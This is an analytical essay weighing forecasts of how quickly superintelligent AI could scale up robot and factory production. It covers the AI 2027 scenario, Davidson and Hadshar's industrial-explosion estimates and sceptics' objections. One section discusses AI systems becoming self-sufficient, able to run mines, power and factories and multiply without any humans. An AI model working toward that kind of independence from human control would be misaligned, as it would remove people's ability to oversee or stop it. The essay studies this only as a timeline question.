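# How Fast Could Superintelligent AI Build Robots and Factories?

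## The claim that industry could turn to robots within a year

Forecasts of advanced AI are mostly about software, such as when AI systems will write all the code, run their own research or outdo human experts. A smaller literature covers how quickly superintelligent AI could then fill the world with robots and the factories that make them. Superintelligent AI means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Some writers expect an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster once machines can build more machines without human labour. Much of the disagreement is about timing, with estimates ranging from months to decades.

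### What AI 2027 describes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most concrete statement of the fast view. This month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over the company's research. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. These dates and the passage about robots belong to the ending in which the company does not slow down.

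Up to that point the physical world has hardly changed. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains why in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. AI research happens inside data centres, so it can speed up without most of the delays of building factories and obeying regulations. Those delays start to matter only once superintelligence exists.

In 2028, the United States and China each create special economic zones to speed up a military buildup. The government waives ordinary rules in these zones, and AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay and build factories, with the AI instructing them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most is used to build more capacity.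 By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully self-sufficient, but that trade with the surrounding human economy makes it grow faster. They expect this trade to matter most at the start, when the zones depend on outside shipments and there is plenty of existing equipment to cannibalise.

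They model the shift on the conversion of car plants to tank and aircraft production in the Second World War, and imagine a similar conversion going about five times faster under AI direction. They call the fivefold figure a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain.

*AI 2027* never presented this scenario as a median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, since 2027 was the lead author's most likely single year and his median was later. The dates have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that step from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines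 Update* (2026). In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) returned most of the way to the original dates. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the scenario's twelve months for turning industry over to robots would still begin around the end of 2027.

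### Measuring a buildout

A million robots a month is a flow, an amount per unit of time. Building the next round of factories depends on the stock, the number of robots in existence. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had more than two million in operation, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Slashdot's *Robots and AI Are Already Remaking the Chinese Economy*. When the flow has only just risen sharply, the stock is still small. If monthly robot output doubled every two months through 2028 and reached a million in December, the whole year's production would be about 3.4 million robots, compared with the twelve million that the December rate might suggest.

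In AI 2027, the whole economy of the zones, including its factories, doubles about once a year. Robot output has to grow far faster than that during 2028 to reach a million a month. The scenario therefore contains two claims that a reader could accept or reject separately. The first is that robot output jumps very quickly at the start, mostly through the conversion of existing plants. The second is that the economy then expands itself steadily, at a rate that would raise output from one million robots a month to two million a month after a year.

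In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the lead time for a new robot factory, which is the wait between ordering it and having it in use. They put it at six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. A new production line then has to ramp up from its first units to full output. Agility, an American robot maker, has a plant with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate its current output at 150 to 500.

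The time it takes to open the first new plant does not determine how fast output grows afterward. If every plant takes nine months to build, a company gets nothing from new plants for nine months, whether it orders one or fifty. But if there are enough builders, machines and parts for fifty sites at once, all fifty can open together, and total output then rises sharply. Conversely, a refitted car plant might deliver its first robots within months, but output could then stall because some part has run out.

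Lead time does affect the growth rate when each generation of plants has to wait for machines made by the previous one, because each generation then takes at least as long as building a plant and ramping it up. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a related point about feedback loops. The owners of a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it at once, but producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had developed a perfect one. That is slower than the scenario, although Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with a shorter Forethought piece on the subject.

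A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits total output at a given moment. Denain and Rivière's humanoid needs six gear units of one type, and the world makes about three million of these a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, production could not exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year. The world also makes seven billion cameras a year, but a plentiful supply of cameras does not raise that limit. When a binding constraint is relieved, another input usually becomes the limit.

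### What goes into a humanoid

A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a person and meant to do work designed for people. It is made of materials similar to a car's, which AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* lists as metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A frame carries the load, a battery supplies the power, and a computer uses camera images to calculate how the limbs should move.

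Most of the mechanical difficulty is in the joints. Each powered joint needs an actuator, the unit that moves it, which usually combines a motor, a gear and sensors. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so a precision gear unit called a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. Sensors measure the joint's angle and the force on it, and some designs also use precision screws that turn rotation into a straight push. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid. Dextrous hands can add many more, and Denain and Rivière put the current version of Tesla's Optimus at roughly 50 actuators per hand. A robot with simple grippers avoids most of these extra parts.

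None of this is exotic or very expensive by industrial standards. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000. AI Frontiers expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if made in the same numbers as cars.

### How many robots the world makes now

Denain and Rivière estimated the 2025 output of five types of robot and the doubling time of each from 2022 to 2025. The last column of the table shows a million robots a month, or twelve million a year, divided by their estimate of 2025 output for each type.

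| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Increase needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 750-fold (9.6 doublings) |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 148-fold (7.2 doublings) |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 21-fold (4.4 doublings) |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | none: about 1.3 million a month already |
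| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | none: about 2.75 million a month already |

The humanoid figure is already out of date, but estimates of the current number differ. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 units worldwide, while *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, gives more than 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report more than 40,000, a count from another Chinese industry body. Some of the difference may come from how each source defines a humanoid. Counterpoint's ranking,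 for instance, includes Galbot, which launched a two-armed robot on wheels in January. Company announcements also make comparison harder because they quote lifetime totals. AgiBot, the largest maker, had produced 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but it shipped only 9,700 in the first half of the year.

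Counterpoint's series is the most convenient one to follow because its implied total for 2025 matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 16,000. Its newest figures, which the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney carried in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), show more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. More than 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025. Growth may have slowed slightly. Shipments in the first half were nearly four times those of a year earlier, a doubling about every six months, while the increase from the first half to the third quarter implies a doubling every eight months. The eight-month figure comes from two rounded numbers, so the difference could easily be noise.

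In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half, more than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13%, or fewer than 3,000 machines, and warehousing and logistics took 5%. TechNode reports that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial applications", but that category may well include shops and rented performers. Denain and Rivière think most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work. They think this probably makes the growth trend anomalous, since it starts from a tiny base and the buyers mostly want robots for research or marketing.

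### How big a jump is a million a month?

Making a million humanoids a month would be a 750-fold increase on 2025 output, as the table shows, or 9.6 doublings. Makers shipped about 5,300 a month in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves a roughly 190-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. Ordinary growth has already covered the other two.

If the remaining 7.6 doublings came every six months, humanoid output would pass a million a month in the spring of 2030 without any help from superintelligence. At eight months each, it would take until the second half of 2031. Commercial forecasts are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects just over 510,000 humanoids for all of 2030, and TechNode reports a similar projection of 500,000. IDC's figure works out to about 42,500 a month, one twenty-fourth of the scenario's rate and two years later than in the scenario. Extrapolating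 a young trend is unreliable, but the market forecasts are also a weak guide here because they are based on demand growing as robots slowly improve. If a superintelligence could make humanoids useful overnight, demand would change at once, and the open question would be how quickly manufacturers could supply them.

The hardest part of the claim is the growth it requires in one year. In an illustrative case, Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoid output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. From there, reaching a million a month by December 2028 would take a 60-fold increase in twelve months, or one doubling every two months. If the first new factories took six to nine of those months to open, nearly all of the increase would have to come from converted plants, or from many new ones opening at almost the same time near the end of the year.

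All of these calculations assume that "robot" means humanoid, but AI 2027 does not say so. It describes a variety of robots, designed by superintelligences to be better and cheaper than existing ones. These robots help to build factories, so the target of a million a month cannot include every kind of wheeled robot. The world already makes more than two million of those a month, most of them vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms are a more plausible candidate, because factories already use them in large numbers. Making a million a month would take a 21-fold increase on 2025 output, which is 4.4 doublings. A buildout that relied mainly on arms and wheeled carriers, with people or a smaller number of humanoids doing the jobs that need legs and hands, would start much closer to its goal than one that needed twelve million humanoids a year.

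## The case for a buildout in months

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that converted car plants could be making a billion robots a year in under five years. In a January 2025 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought five years was about right if humans ran the effort. With superintelligence in charge, he guessed that output would reach a billion a year after about one year. That is a far bigger buildout than the one depicted in *AI 2027*, which appeared a few months later.

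### A billion robots a year

Kokotajlo first considered a world without superintelligence in which people see humanoid robots as the key to winning a war. From a quick look at the figures, he judged that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in the first year or two, then slowed to doubling every year. He inferred that humanoid output might grow tenfold a year, at least for a couple of years. Five years of such growth would raise output from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Todd broadly agreed, but noted that the wartime economies had not quite sustained tenfold annual growth for that long.

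Kokotajlo then supposed that superintelligent AIs direct the work at every level and that governments waive the red tape. He guessed that output would then reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, and that most of them would be much more sophisticated than today's. He found it easier to imagine things going faster than slower, though he acknowledged that he might be biased. Doing five years' work in one is the same fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 uses for converting factories.

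Kokotajlo explained his reasoning further in a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that a company with superintelligence would need some way to act on the physical world, whether to make a profit or gain military strength, so it would buy car plants or form partnerships with their owners. Besides humanoids, it would make mining and construction robots, driverless vehicles and the machine tools for the next round of factories. He expects hardware production to be more of a bottleneck than software, since a superintelligence would by definition need no more practice than a person to learn a physical task.

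The interviewer asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay the buildout. "Enormously," Kokotajlo answered. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He argues that past mobilisations ran into the same obstacles, so their speed already includes the time people spent overcoming them. Adding a further delay for regulation would count it twice. A good objection would have to name a specific input that even a superintelligence could not obtain sooner, and he says none of the minerals he looked into came close to being one. This is a fair reply about obstacles that existed in the 1940s, but it does not cover inputs that wartime aircraft plants never needed, such as advanced computer chips.

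A billion robots a year is 83 million a month, about 80 times the rate that AI 2027 shows a year after superintelligence. Kokotajlo does not seem to have explained the difference, but it may reflect the slowdown he had noticed in the aircraft figures. If output rises tenfold over the first one or two years and then doubles annually, it grows 80- to 160-fold in five years, compared with 100,000-fold if it rises tenfold every year. If superintelligence compressed those five years into 2028, and output started from the 200,000 humanoids a year in Denain and Rivière's illustrative case, production would reach 1.3 to 2.7 million robots a month by December, close to the rate in AI 2027.

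The starting date could also explain the gap. In AI 2027, the special economic zones appear only after the AI's public release around the middle of 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier guess implies a tenfold increase every two and a half months, and at that rate an 80-fold gap amounts to less than five months of growth. The billion-a-year figure therefore depends heavily on how long the fastest phase of a mobilisation can last.

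### Shulman's argument from copying

The underlying idea came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how many people at AI companies picture the future. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which AI 2027 links to, he discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. He set out the economics at length a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

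Shulman argues that when the number of workers doubles, output at least doubles once buildings and machines catch up. Computers have not had this effect because they could do only a small share of the economy's tasks, and more computing was of limited use without more of everything else. He estimates that doubling computing has historically raised the industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. If AI and robots could do every job, he would expect revenue to at least double each time computing doubled. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its components. Some complex organisms copy themselves in days, so every few months could be a conservative estimate, according to the interview's introduction.

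Shulman thinks this argument largely works without superintelligence, even if AI only reaches the upper end of human ability, because duplicating existing industrial processes is enough to raise output. He also argues that a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in construction isn't absurd, because the number of builders grows along with the amount of building. If each group of 10,000 people can build itself a power plant, a society with a thousand times as many people can build a thousand times as many plants in the same period.

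The difficulty for a forecast of months is that factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and how much time is disputed. Shulman gives a good reason to expect a fully automated economy to keep doubling, but his argument does not establish how long the first doubling would take. The economy would have to copy all its components, including the ones that take longest to make.

### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

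Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to quantify the process in *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper for Forethought that they call a rough research note. They divide the explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

In the first stage, people do the physical work under AI instruction, as they do in AI 2027's zones. This requires no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, then round the result down from twelve.

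Some evidence supports the first two factors. Studies of mostly manual jobs imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The worker figure assumes a bell curve, so it would be too low if a few people were many times better than everyone else. The third factor looks optimistic for the world as a whole, because manual workers far outnumber office workers and there may not be enough office workers to move.

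Multiplying the factors is also generous. A firm's productivity depends partly on its workers' productivity, so the first two gains may overlap. And better instructions can't make a furnace or a gear-grinding machine run ten times faster. Still, a tenfold gain would raise output from 200,000 humanoids a year to two million, and a sixfold expansion of capacity would then reach the AI 2027 figure. The tenfold gain would have to arrive almost at once, though, and Davidson and Hadshar say its speed would depend on regulation and on how quickly people adapt.

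Human workers eventually reach their limits, and robots take over more of the work. The second stage is complete when AI-directed machines can do every physical task, including making more machines. A set of factories can replicate itself collectively, with some machines making parts for others, so no single robot needs to be able to build a copy of itself. Many of the early robots may be humanoids because existing equipment is designed for people, but later designs don't have to be human-shaped.

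In the third stage, very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be the quickest because smaller things are generally faster to build. It matters little for the first year unless superintelligence can skip the earlier stages, a possibility they mention but leave out of their main estimate.

### The estimate of a one-year doubling time

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully autonomous robots with present-day physical technology would double in number in about a year.

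The first, which Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder suggested, compares the value factories add each year with what they are worth. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, and all that value takes the form of new factories and machines, its owners could build a second one after a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The paper gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, but that the time needed to build factories would lengthen it. They estimate roughly a year or less.

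This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it covers a whole industrial sector and uses real accounts. It leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers rely on, which would also have to double. It also assumes that plants now making food, medicine and furniture could make industrial equipment of the same value. Both simplifications make the doubling time look shorter.

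The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average person might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. A robot's price today includes only a small share of its factory's cost, which is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double in one year, that share rises tenfold. Building factories quickly is also expensive, and a five-month doubling time would require building them in weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and management bring it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. The method also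 values robot labour at today's wages, but those wages would fall as robots became plentiful, so each later robot would take longer to pay for itself.

The paper is inconsistent about the initial doubling time. Its main text puts it "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Even at one doubling a year, going from 200,000 robots a year to twelve million would take almost six years. However, Davidson and Hadshar expect existing plants that switch to making robots to speed up the start, and their one-year figure describes robots that have to build their own factories.

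They also expect the doubling time to shrink as robots become cheaper to make. From cost declines in other industries, they estimate that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Across the American economy, it takes about three doublings to halve costs. If robots followed that pattern from a one-year start, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the three after that nine months. If this continued, the intervals would add up to six years, by which point growth would have hit some physical limit. The total would be two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling of the stock, and ten years if it took five. Small differences in the learning rate, which is poorly measured, therefore change the forecast a great deal.

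Davidson and Hadshar extend the same extrapolation to about 100 trillion humanoids, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. At that point, the doubling time is a few days in their conservative case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the aggressive one. No factory could double in under a second, so at least the aggressive extrapolation must fail well before then. Davidson and Hadshar warn that any type of equipment that improved more slowly than robots could hold back the rest.

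### Comparisons with car plants, grass and fruit flies

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue more simply that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Their example is Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They estimate the plant's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It would produce that weight in cars in under five months. A skyscraper is probably heavier for its floor area than a low factory, so the true time may be shorter.

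The calculation shows that a large factory can process its own weight in material quickly. But a car plant assembles steel, battery cells and electronics that other factories have made. A fair test of self-copying would include the weight of those suppliers and of the steelworks and mines that supply them. The plant would also have to produce factories rather than cars. Much of a factory's weight is concrete and structural steel, but the machine tools inside are far harder to make per ton. The weight comparison gives five months and the accounts of American manufacturing give two years, which suggests how much these omissions may matter.

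Biology provides much faster examples. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that some plants and insects double in weeks and bacteria in hours, and they imagine an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave the example of grass, which needs little more than sunlight and water to double every few weeks. Since grass can double that quickly, no law of physics prevents a collection of machines from doing the same.

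Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains because bacteria seem to them too simple to compare with useful machines. Two fruit flies in ideal conditions could become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of roughly one day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time for robots. By January 2026, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill were discussing weekly doubling times in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation that also covers the limits set by natural resources.

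These examples are good evidence that very fast replication is possible, and evolution may not have found the fastest way. But they are little evidence of what could happen by 2028. Grass makes only more grass, while an industrial economy has to make thousands of different products, some of them at temperatures or precisions that no organism needs. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that nobody knows how to instruct a fruit fly to build a gearbox. Getting from today's factories to machines that replicate like insects would require a long series of inventions, and we can't infer from biology how long superintelligence would take to make them. Kokotajlo himself places such speeds at the end of the process, which starts out resembling a wartime economy.

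### Profit and rivalry

A fast buildout also needs customers and investors. Todd estimates that a humanoid would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of a human worker in a rich country. Running the AI might initially cost as much as $10 an hour, but he expects better algorithms to make this cost negligible within six years. He thinks demand could quickly reach about a billion robots a year. Kokotajlo adds that investors who had already made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to finance whatever it proposed next.

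Supply might not keep up with demand on that scale. Denain and Rivière looked at industries that had sudden surges in demand and found that growth sped up by at most about 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. For robots, that implies doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and ten to sixteen months for more mature types. None of those industries had superintelligent managers, so people who expect a fast buildout can accept this record and still expect faster growth. But AI 2027's figure would require a doubling every two months.

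Rivalry between states could add to the pressure to build quickly. Shulman argues that a country that held back could face rivals with economies ten, a hundred and eventually a thousand times as large as its own. Kokotajlo expects the United States and China to see the military danger, if only because their AIs would point it out. In Forethought's conversation, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial race.

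Such a race would make governments more willing to take over factories and suspend rules, but it could also give them a reason to negotiate. Kokotajlo hopes they will agree on a slower, more measured transition. He accepts that international regulation could delay the buildout, although he does not expect it.

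## The case that physical industry will take decades

Many people who follow robotics expect a buildout on this scale to take decades. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, argued for this view in a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. The debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, was about when AI systems might become self-sufficient, meaning they could keep themselves running and increase their numbers even if every human died. Such systems would have to operate mines, power stations, chip factories and robots without human labour.

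Cotra had already called this plausible within five to ten years in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), and in the debate she said it was more likely than not within ten. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Self-sufficiency is a much harder milestone than a million robots a month, because it rules out human help. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of these people and hopes they would refuse. AI 2027's special economic zones rely on such AI-directed workers, so a reader could share Lee's 50-year median and still think the zones' factories were possible.

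### Three claims that sceptics combine

Sceptics usually make some mixture of three claims: that robots aren't good enough yet, that industry couldn't make them quickly, and that buyers would be slow to adopt them. Even careful writers group these claims together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses barriers to adoption and the time needed to build factories under one heading, the "diffusion crux".

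The distinction matters because the fast view only describes what could happen if superintelligence existed and powerful people wanted robots badly. That forecast could be right even if today's robots are poor, since a superintelligence might improve them. It could also be right if ordinary buyers are slow to buy robots, because most of the zones' new capacity goes into building more capacity. Only the claim that industry couldn't make robots quickly directly contradicts the forecast.

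Lee makes all three claims, as does Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on adoption and on how slowly AI products improve when they have to learn from the real world. Alberto Romero, who criticised AI 2027 shortly after it appeared, writes mostly about human resistance.

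### Hands, wear and repairs

Lee thinks current humanoids fall well short of the human body in two ways. The first is handling objects. A robot can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and human hands have many touch sensors that help with this. Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the large sums now going into training humanoids won't give them this skill. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. He has called the idea of an all-purpose humanoid "pure fantasy thinking", according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, by contrast, says Tesla will start selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027.

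Lee is also concerned about endurance. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions. He argues that nobody will find a robot worth using, however well it moves, if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory.

Wear also limits how many robots can exist at once. If each robot lasts one year, factories making a million a month, the rate in AI 2027, can sustain at most 12 million. If each lasts ten years, the same factories could eventually sustain 120 million. Keeping 100 million one-year robots in service would require 100 million replacements a year, more than eight times the output in AI 2027. Repairs can extend a robot's life, but they use parts and labour that could have gone into new robots.

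Cotra replies that humanoid robots are probably limited more by their control software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. Companies already make thousands of humanoids, so if she is right, a superintelligence could make existing robots far more useful by sending them new software. She is less sure about hands, and would like to know whether engineers could build a great one for $100 million. If they could, that would suggest that the obstacle is cost rather than knowledge.

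Her reply works better against the dexterity problem than against wear. Clever control can make up for a clumsy hand to some extent, and Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with, say, bigger knobs. Software can reduce the strain on an elbow motor, but it can't make a bad one last for years. A superintelligence could design a better motor, but it would still have to test it, and a short trial can only partly reproduce years of use. Robots that could repair one another would help a great deal. Lee agrees that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing the robots.

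### From a prototype to 100 million robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. That still requires steep growth. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million would take about 17 doublings, or one every 7 to 14 months. Humanoid shipments have recently been doubling every six to eight months.

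Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed the robots were good enough and that makers produced 1,000 in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. If production kept doubling, the total would pass 100 million in the seventeenth year and a billion in the twentieth, which falls within Lee's range. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable once they have started. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when to start counting the years. Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already be good enough, while Lee thinks an adequate prototype is a long way off and that nobody can predict when makers will solve the repair problem.

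Lee's 10 to 20 years also seems to be for an industry that people run in the ordinary way. If superintelligence sped up the work fivefold, as AI 2027 assumes for converting factories, that time would fall to two to four years. The target of 100 million robots is also much larger than the one in AI 2027. Making that many would take more than eight years at a million a month.

Another objection, from people who have worked in industrial plants, is that a factory's problems are numerous and very specific. Even bending sheet metal is hard to get right, because the metal springs back a little after each bend, by an amount that depends on the alloy, the thickness and the direction in which the mill rolled it. A machine trained on one batch can bend the next one wrong. A new plant has hundreds of tasks like this, and intelligent newcomers struggle with them until a specialist helps.

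This is a good reason to expect slow ramp-ups, even in a factory with a brilliant manager, but a weaker reason to expect every later factory to be equally slow. An AI that directed many plants could immediately share each solution with all of them, which rival companies don't do. It would still have to find each solution first, often by trying things on a real machine, and Lee adds that much of the existing know-how is tacit.

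Lee also points to jobs across the economy that robots can mostly but not entirely do. Someone has to climb telephone poles, pull cables through crawl spaces and deal with surprises at a particular mine in Chile. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of such work with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because a humanoid that could do everything would cost more and break more often. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do the rest too, and that a large AI civilisation might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps millions or more.

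Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, still needs people to support its driverless cars. In a 2026 review of his own predictions, Brooks counts three groups of them. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. He adds that food-delivery robots involve at least three people per order, although one of them is the customer. But Brooks's current company has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America with no remote operators, so the need for human help varies a lot with the setting.

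Scattered jobs that machines can't do are a serious obstacle to self-sufficiency, because with no people alive, industry couldn't run even if those jobs were only 1% of the work. They matter less for a buildout when billions of people are available to work. If machines did 99% of every job, the existing workforce could in principle support a hundred times as much output. The practical difficulty would be getting people with the right skills to the right places.

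In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that expanding supply chains, deployment and customer support has always taken enormous effort, and complains that people expect it to happen by itself. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks replied that people make the same mistake about every new technology.

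His examples, from sailing ships to shipping containers, are good evidence of how human societies have absorbed inventions. But people did the designing, persuading and organising in every case, and the fast view assumes that AI would do that work. Kokotajlo asks for objections that name an input a superintelligence couldn't obtain sooner, and neither Brooks nor Lee offers one. Precision gears and computer chips are better candidates for such an input.

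### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee's favourite example is a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies, essentially a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he watched these robots bring lunch to people at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them. Lee isn't certain why, but he suspects a combination of thin profit margins, maintenance work and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable.

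Starship, founded in 2014, has more than 3,000 robots and has completed ten million deliveries in eight countries, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). The company says each delivery already costs $3–4 less than one by a human courier. Growth may soon accelerate, since estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* gives a target of 12,000 robots by 2027. Serve, a competitor, operates in 44 American cities, and S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect its revenue to rise almost tenfold this year, to $26 million. Some of that increase may come from a business Serve bought in January rather than from sidewalk robots.

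Waymo's recent record is similar. Lee said Waymo would need years to expand until most taxis were driverless, even though its technology basically worked. In September 2026 it opened to the public in three more cities, bringing its total to 14 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had 4,000 cars in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which would mean doubling its fleet about every six months. Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Besides demand, empty miles may be a difficulty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) found that Waymo provided a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but that its cars drive nearly half of their miles without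 a passenger.

These companies are good evidence that a working demonstration can precede a large business by many years, but we can't infer much from them about how quickly factories could make robots. Tesla's Shanghai plant builds 20,000 cars in about ten days. Waymo has to add sensors and computers to its cars, but it spent most of its history making the software safe, satisfying regulators and looking for a profitable way to operate. A government that wanted robots for a military buildout wouldn't have to wait for them to be profitable.

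The same applies to most of Romero's objections. In his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), he argues that AI 2027 comes too close to treating superintelligence as omnipotence. He lists eight kinds of friction, including paperwork, panicking politicians, mass protests and workers attached to old routines. Only one concerns manufacturing. He asks whether an AI could make robots as quickly as it updates its own software. It couldn't, but the fast view doesn't depend on that speed.

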